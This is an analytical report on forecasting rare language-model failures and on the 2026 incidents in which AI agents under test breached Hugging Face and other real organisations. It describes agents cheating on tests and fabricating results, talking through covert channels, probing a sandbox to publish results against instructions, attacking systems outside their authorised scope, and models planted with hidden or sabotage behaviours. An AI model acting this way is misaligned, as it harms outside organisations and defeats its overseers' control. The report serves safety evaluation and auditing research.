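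Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that let a model recognise a traditional test, but it can expose only the failures that ordinary requests provoke. OpenAI's experiments could not be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so a disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly not appear. To look for failures that rare, developers still have to construct unusual situations, which models recognise most easily as tests.

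## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a chatbot fails severely once in every 10 million conversations. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* conversations is

chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10 million and *n* at 1 million, this is about 10%. Nine times out of ten, a developer who tests a million conversations will see no severe failures. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations a day, it will fail severely about once a day.

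A test with no failures still limits how common the failure can be. The upper 95% bound is the highest failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would all be clean at least 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million conversations |
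|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that passes a test of 100 prompts could therefore still fail on 3% of similar prompts. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Running 100 prompts 100 times each produces 10,000 replies but tests only those 100 prompts. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

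### Prompts that fail only sometimes

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same prompt a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving five models 313 harmful requests, such as a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details, without attempting a jailbreak. For each request, the researchers first took one reply with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then 10,000 replies with the usual randomness.

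| Model | Parameters | Released | Requests with a harmful answer, one reply | Requests with at least one, 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | September 2024 | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | July 2024 | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | September 2024 | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | December 2024 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7 billion | November 2025 | 0.3% | 17.9% |

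An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and not every answer counted as harmful on this test could readily cause serious harm. Still, a model that passes a prompt once may have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a billion chance of failing it on another try, and a pass-or-fail mark doesn't show which.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those hidden probabilities to predict failures that a test did not produce. Most of the authors work at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

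1. Collect *m* test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query *i*, estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. The paper calls this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln *p*ᵢ), which rises with *p*ᵢ and spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
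5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert it back into a probability.

Setting *S* equal to 1/*n* gives the forecast:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

*Q*(*n*) is the forecast failure probability of the riskiest query among *n*. (The paper prints the first formula with −*b*, but +*b* follows from its previous line.)

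The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies extremes such as the highest flood in a century. In big samples, the largest values tend to follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line nearly straight at high scores. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

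In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. (Fitting the formula to these two points, instead of the usual ten, gives *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5.) The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000. The formula implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, or once in 60 replies, although a test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no failures.

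Many less risky queries add to the danger. The chance of at least one bad reply is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* gets a bad reply. In this example, it is roughly 10% for 100,000 queries. The forecast is also sensitive to the fitted line. If the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time instead of a third, the riskiest query fails once in 180 replies.

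### How far off the forecasts were

To test misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and usually measured the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. To test misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

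The forecasts used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for the chance of any bad reply. The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table converts the paper's average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

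| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad reply | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the riskiest instructions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions above a set probability | 11 | 12,500 |

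The extreme-value method did better in every row, but the baseline was weak. The two methods had similar errors on misaligned actions averaged over sets of ten questions. The factor of 47 also reflects some very large misses, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. Before a release, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. For the riskiest misuse query, 34% of the extreme-value method's forecasts were underestimates, compared with 72% of the baseline's.

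A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of danger. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check in which they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that would reveal such instructions. Forecasts for the riskiest of up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The assumption that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in use was off by a factor of 3. This assumption is a fairer comparison than the log-normal curve because it needs no statistics.

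None of these experiments reached the scale of a real product. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and the experiments covered at most about three. Jones and colleagues nonetheless argue that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. The error in the forecast chance of at least one bad reply grew slowly, from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to 23 at 500,000, but they built the larger sets by reusing the same 100,000 queries.

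### Reaching rare failures with fewer replies

Sampling thousands of replies to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for having done so. To make the unsafe version, they weaken the internal activity associated with refusing. Their estimate for a query *c* is

risk(*c*) ≈ (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*) / *q*(*x*ᵢ | *c*)] · *h*(*x*ᵢ)

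Here *k* is the number of replies, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th reply, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions would produce it, and *h* is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The sum of these weights divided by 500 is 0.0001, which is the original model's actual rate. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. In practice there are many harmful answers with different weights, so Angell and colleagues search for an unsafe version that stays close enough to the original to keep the estimate stable.

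The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions for each. But the direct estimates used 10,000 replies per query, too few to check the smallest results, some of which are below one in a billion. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

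Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk of unseen queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, then randomly chose 30% of the 7,725 rewordings for evaluation and used the rest to stand in for later use. If *F*(τ) is the share of evaluated queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a risk above τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one in 1,000 evaluated queries has a risk above τ, the chance for 1,000 new queries is 63%. They report that these forecasts were reliable at several thresholds.

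This is a much easier test than forecasting for a real release. Each request had 25 rewordings, and nearly every request had rewordings in both parts, so the model faced new wording but no new subjects. Angell and colleagues also did not fit an extreme-value curve. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds a threshold, their formula gives a risk of zero, whereas the 3/*n* rule allows for up to 0.13% of new queries exceeding it.

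*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a different technique for rare prompts. It starts with random prompts, keeps the tenth with the most extreme results, makes small changes to them, and repeats. With Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the random prompts produced replies longer than 440 tokens. Among variations that also passed 440, a tenth passed 645. Among variations that passed 645, a third reached 20,000 or more. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33 gives an estimate that 0.33% of random prompts produce replies of at least 20,000 tokens.

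This method needs no access to the model's internals, so Eshra and colleagues could also test commercial models. From 3,700 replies, they estimated that 0.03% of prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6 run past 20,000 tokens. Direct sampling of the same number of replies would have produced about one such case. However, they studied only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste money but seldom cause serious harm. They checked the method against direct sampling in four cases and do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

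### Three ways to break a forecast

All these estimates depend on where the queries come from. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and changing that model sometimes changed the results drastically. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano ran past 20,000 tokens on 55% of prompts from one source but only 0.9% of those from another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models on the same prompts, not for predicting failure rates in use. Jones and colleagues want to predict those rates, and hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They suggest collecting queries in a small beta test, but accept that this cannot account for later changes, such as customers finding new uses for a more capable model.

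The tail of a distribution can change shape, as it did for the lengths of Qwen3-14B's replies. The longest 10% began at 440 tokens and the longest 1% at 645. On that trend, the longest 0.33% would begin below 800 tokens, but they ran to at least 20,000, probably because the model had stopped answering and got stuck. The failure probabilities that Jones and colleagues extrapolate could jump in the same way if a rare kind of query triggers a different fault. They acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the true tail, and propose checking the fit for each forecast and updating it as real queries come in.

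People who want a harmful answer can also adapt by repeating a query after a refusal or rewording it. A query that fails once in 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Rewording can raise the risk even more. When Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the risk of a harmful answer at about one in a million. One of the 25 rewordings, none of them designed as a jailbreak, raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues suggest sampling queries from a known jailbreaking method, which would cover only attackers who use that method. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later research, although they think monitoring the riskiest queries during use would help.

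### Searching for faults that someone planted

Developers can also search for failures deliberately. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that its tool, run on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Such a search can find failures that random sampling would miss, but it does not measure how often they would happen. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

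Forecasts can make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used theirs to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecast's accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

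Nobody can count the faults a search misses in an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list. Researchers therefore train faults into models and test whether auditors who aren't told what the faults are can find them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder. It planted 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations, in 56 versions of the same model, and trained the versions not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied text for the model to continue.

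Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. For models trained on examples of the behaviour and with the stronger of two methods to stop them confessing, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent found flattery easily, because it appears in many replies, but rarely found a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Severe failures that depend on an unusual trigger are more like the second case.

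Some misses may be due more to the planted faults than to the auditors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed a preregistered check, which required the model to clearly show its planted behaviour when triggered and the original model to show it much less often. The paper's own detection method, which retrains a limited set of a model's parameters, worked on all 7. These results cannot simply replace the 58%, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran their main tests on a larger model and found that every version showed its behaviour more than the original did.

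Faults that emerge from ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas faults from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their agent also had to submit ten guesses every time, so its success rate does not show how often it would report a fault in a model that has none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

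Detection rates like these determine how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden fault, and the audit never flags a sound model. A clean result then lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 10% if the audit detects 58% of faults, but only to about 16% if it detects 22%.

### Rare failures compared with size and age

None of these studies tests whether its estimates predict failures better than size or age, but some of the published figures allow a rough check. Among the five models that Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 times per request, the smallest gave harmful answers to the most requests and the newest to the fewest. Size was otherwise a poor guide, since Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B have about the same number of parameters but answered 64% and 18% of requests harmfully at least once. Release date was a somewhat better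 guide. Sampling only one reply per request ranked the models in the same order, apart from a tie, although four of the scores rested on five harmful answers or fewer. The extra 9,999 replies therefore added little to the ranking of these five models and were far more useful for showing how large the risk was.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on the same source of prompts, and the estimated rate of overlong replies ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The rate's rank correlation with parameter count is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-14B both have about 14 billion parameters and came out in April 2025, but Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on every prompt and Qwen3-14B did so on 0.4%. A forecast based on size and age would have been the same for both. However, a buyer could have guessed part of the difference without a test,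 because Phi-4-reasoning's developers trained it to reason at length.

AuditBench holds size and age constant. All 56 models in its main tests started from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so anything the auditors found was information that size and age could not provide. But every model had a planted fault. To measure how well an audit separates dangerous models from sound ones, researchers would need to add versions with harmless training and let the auditors report that they had found nothing.

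## What tests had shown before the serious incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. Because these incidents involved real victims and named models, researchers can ask what testers had measured beforehand and whether it pointed to this kind of harm. People study such cases because something went wrong, so the cases can show that a check missed a dangerous model but not how often it would have flagged a safe one.

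They are also prone to hindsight bias, because investigators who know what happened know which records to search. The table below separates what people recorded at the time from what came out later. It draws mainly on OpenAI's technical report on the break-in and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), along with reports by METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

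| Date in 2026 | Recorded at the time | Established or disclosed later |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nothing | A Claude model breached a real organisation during a test |
| 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access by agents | Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May |
| 26 June | METR reported frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | On the same day, agents in an OpenAI cyber test gained administrator rights on a shared internal system |
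| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to that test, and they let it continue | The agents kept their access until 5 July |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the system and resumed cyber tests | The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp how much the agents were communicating |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face came under attack | OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July |
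| Early September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a report of simulated attacks in AISI's tests | How often the model attempts such attacks in use is still unknown |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model has no record in public use |

### Which models attacked Hugging Face

The two models identified in OpenAI's report were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unnamed research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that was not supposed to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They attributed about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and about 5% to Sol.

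The best-known warning concerned Sol, the minor participant. METR had tested it before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted information about hidden tests. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in internal use, including attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card (its published safety report) that Sol sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

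Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. This was a far more serious form of the cheating METR had already seen in Sol, but METR did not predict that it would reach an outside company. Its tests focused on what Sol could do, because METR thought ability limited the risk of catastrophe more than intentions did.

METR called the overt cheating "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch more dangerous tendencies, because OpenAI had found the internal incidents through its monitoring and reported them. The break-in weakens this argument, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were responsible. It does not refute the argument, because METR was referring to tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. METR also wrote that much less misbehaviour in future models could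 make it more worried, because those models might have learned to hide it. This concern is reasonable, but it makes the cheating rate hard to use in a release decision. Evaluators would have to decide in advance how high or how low a rate would justify a delay.

Cheating also made METR's measurement of Sol's ability unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol's was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

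### Whether size or date would have singled them out

OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol, so a rule based on size would have treated them alike. The research model had been trained to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why it accounted for most of the attack. But its 95% share does not by itself show that it was more likely than Sol to join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 95% of them used the research model, the two models would have joined at the same rate.

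The research model had no release date, so a check based on release date could not have flagged it. A regulator who watched every new frontier model would have included Sol, but would have had no reason to look for cheating in particular. Ranking models by general ability would not have singled Sol out either. By METR's standard scoring, it was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol's cheating rate did distinguish it from other public models, which is some evidence that a behavioural test can add to what release date and general ability show. But that evidence comes from one model, and METR never tested the research model before the attack.

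The attack surprised professionals who study such risks. One of the investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The post is weak evidence of what people expected beforehand, because the investigator wrote it after the attack. A written forecast from June would be far more useful.

### Warnings from OpenAI's internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, so that it could publish results outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured such failures.

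OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on its failures. Several weeks before the post, it restored limited access with closer monitoring. The post and the incident report both describe persistent internal models, but neither identifies them as the same model. The earlier failures suggest that persistence was dangerous, but they do not show that OpenAI had already tested the model that later led the attack. The closer monitoring did not protect the cyber tests, because OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work.

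The most specific warnings came from the cyber tests. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using a shared system to communicate, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The signs resembled the eventual failure more closely than any benchmark score did, but how useful they were as warnings also depends on how many similar alerts were not followed by a serious failure.

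After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the model had increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. So even if OpenAI had counted all unauthorised messages at the time, the total would not have shown this rise.

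Agents' behaviour also depended on the tasks they were given. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyber test, and some were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised channel. Agents were also more likely to join the channel when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The same model could therefore have seemed harmless in a short test with only solvable tasks.

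Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so these findings rest on OpenAI's own review. They also relied heavily on agents running Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. They found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

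After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It found that six had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. In each, Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network and told it there was no internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

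| Model | Runs | What happened when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4, all against one organisation | It recognised the system as real in all four and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It considered this possibility but decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic's earlier cyber tests, reported in the system card for Mythos 5, included CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks of a model's ability to find new security flaws. The models in these incidents used only basic techniques. A high benchmark score would have shown that Mythos 5 could do far more damage than it did, but neither benchmark measures whether a model stops once it has reason to think its target is real.

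A developer could test for that by gradually giving the model evidence that a simulated target belonged to a real company. Evaluation awareness would complicate the result, but in this incident Mythos 5 did harm partly because it mistook a real situation for a test.

The newest of the three models behaved best and the oldest worst, the opposite of what someone who expected newer models to be worse would have predicted. Only the newest model stopped, although it had already gone further than Anthropic wanted. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so this order had a one-in-six chance of appearing even if age made no difference. The three also faced different scenarios. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions and says it would need more tests.

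The six runs are also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. They amount to one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, but many of the others may never have offered a route to a real target. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs in which it recognised the target as real. That result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 47% even if the runs were independent, which they may not be, since all four came from one scenario. Still, the four runs suggest that the problem could be common under the right conditions, despite the very low overall rate.

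Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims don't match its developers'. The open connection supports this view, since closing it would have prevented the harm. However, the models' different responses show that their behaviour also affected how far the harm went. Anthropic therefore needed both a check of the network settings before the test, as a safeguard, and a check of whether models stop, as an indicator.

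### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AISI had a similar problem when it tested seven models over 122 runs and let agents use the live internet. The agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unauthorised actions outside that network, and that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet.

AISI then tested OpenAI's models in a full simulation, where an attack could not reach anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did, but it sometimes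 took an automated reply telling it to use its judgement as approval.

The two percentages are consistent with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the gap of 23 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 8 to 37) is too large to be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of about 6%, almost the same as Sol's, and still make no attacks in 48 runs.

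OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol the other way round. Its safety overview for Astra's release reported that, in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions and attempts to get around controls. Both results could be correct, because AISI gave the models a cyber task and switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. OpenAI's result may be more relevant to a buyer of office software, and AISI's to a security agency.

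The disagreement shows that conclusions about a model's behavior depend heavily on the choice of test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out AISI's results, although the system card included them. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that the newer model was simply better behaved.

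Ranking the three models by release date, from GPT-5.5 to Astra, gives the same order as AISI's test, so the test added little to the ranking. It did give an estimate of how often the behaviour occurred and showed what kind of behaviour to guard against. OpenAI had also recognised the danger before release. When it gave Astra its highest cyber rating on 1 September, it listed unauthorised action by the model itself as one of two main routes to severe harm.

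AISI said the main limitation of its results was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It thought the model might attempt such attacks elsewhere, but did not claim that the 29.2% figure predicted behavior in public use. The public version has safeguards designed to block these attacks. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident suggest that such safeguards could have a large effect, since a product's usual instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems in the cyber test more than a hundredfold.

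Later incidents have not settled how well these tests predict harm. Help Net Security reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare statistics portal, but does not say which model the agent used. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the British government had not disclosed by December who was behind a major AI-assisted attack on its benefits department. Neither case can be evidence for or against a particular test until investigators identify the models.

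### AISI's failed forecast

AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the simulated company network it had built as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

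The forecast was therefore wrong before AISI published the results in December. A regulator who relied on Sol's complete failure as an early warning would have had no intermediate score from which to predict Astra's success, which also shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Release order again matched the ranking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2.

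AISI's test was easier than intended because a network error gave the models a better starting position. There was also no security team trying to stop them. Most importantly, AISI had told the models to attack this network, so their success is weak evidence of whether they would attack systems they had not been told to attack. It is evidence of how much harm they could do if they did.

### Tests that came before any release decision

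Checks tied to public release came too late for several of these failures. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the harm happened during tests meant to inform later safeguards. The model that led the Hugging Face attack would never have undergone a release check, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

Testers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a model may be most dangerous when they know least about it. Checks meant to predict failures in such tests have to be done before the first run in which the model has tools and a possible route to outside systems. The evidence available by then includes the behaviour of earlier models and records from the new model's training. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests throughout a model's development, including on models that it uses only internally.

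Training records look promising in hindsight. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its methods after learning what to look for, and catching one known incident does not establish a false-alarm rate. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 harmless runs, it would still produce about 1,000 false alarms per million, and staff who had seen hundreds of them might dismiss a real warning.

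Tests built from past incidents avoid some of this guesswork. OpenAI says that improving its long-running model on such tests led to safer behaviour in later use, though its post includes no figures. AISI also found information from earlier incidents useful in testing Astra, but cautioned that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem. An incident-based test can catch a repeat of the Hugging Face attack but miss a new kind of failure, just as OpenAI's existing tests missed failures in its long-running model.

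### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra leaves unknown

In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models.

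This is the year's clearest case of a test result stopping a release. But because the system wasn't released, we can't tell whether the test was right (the selective labels problem).

The record of GPT-6.2 Astra can't show whether its predecessor, GPT-6.1, would have caused severe failures. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, TRT Haber reports. If GPT-6.2 causes no severe failures, the reason could be better training, the safeguards, or that GPT-6.1 would have been safe too. If it does cause one, GPT-6.1 still might not have done so.

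OpenAI could learn more by running GPT-6.1 in the same simulations as the versions it released, then checking whether the simulations ranked the released versions correctly by their behaviour in use. To do this, it would need to keep the shelved model available. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was sensible for security, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could study what the model had done in July but could not test whether an earlier check would have caught it.
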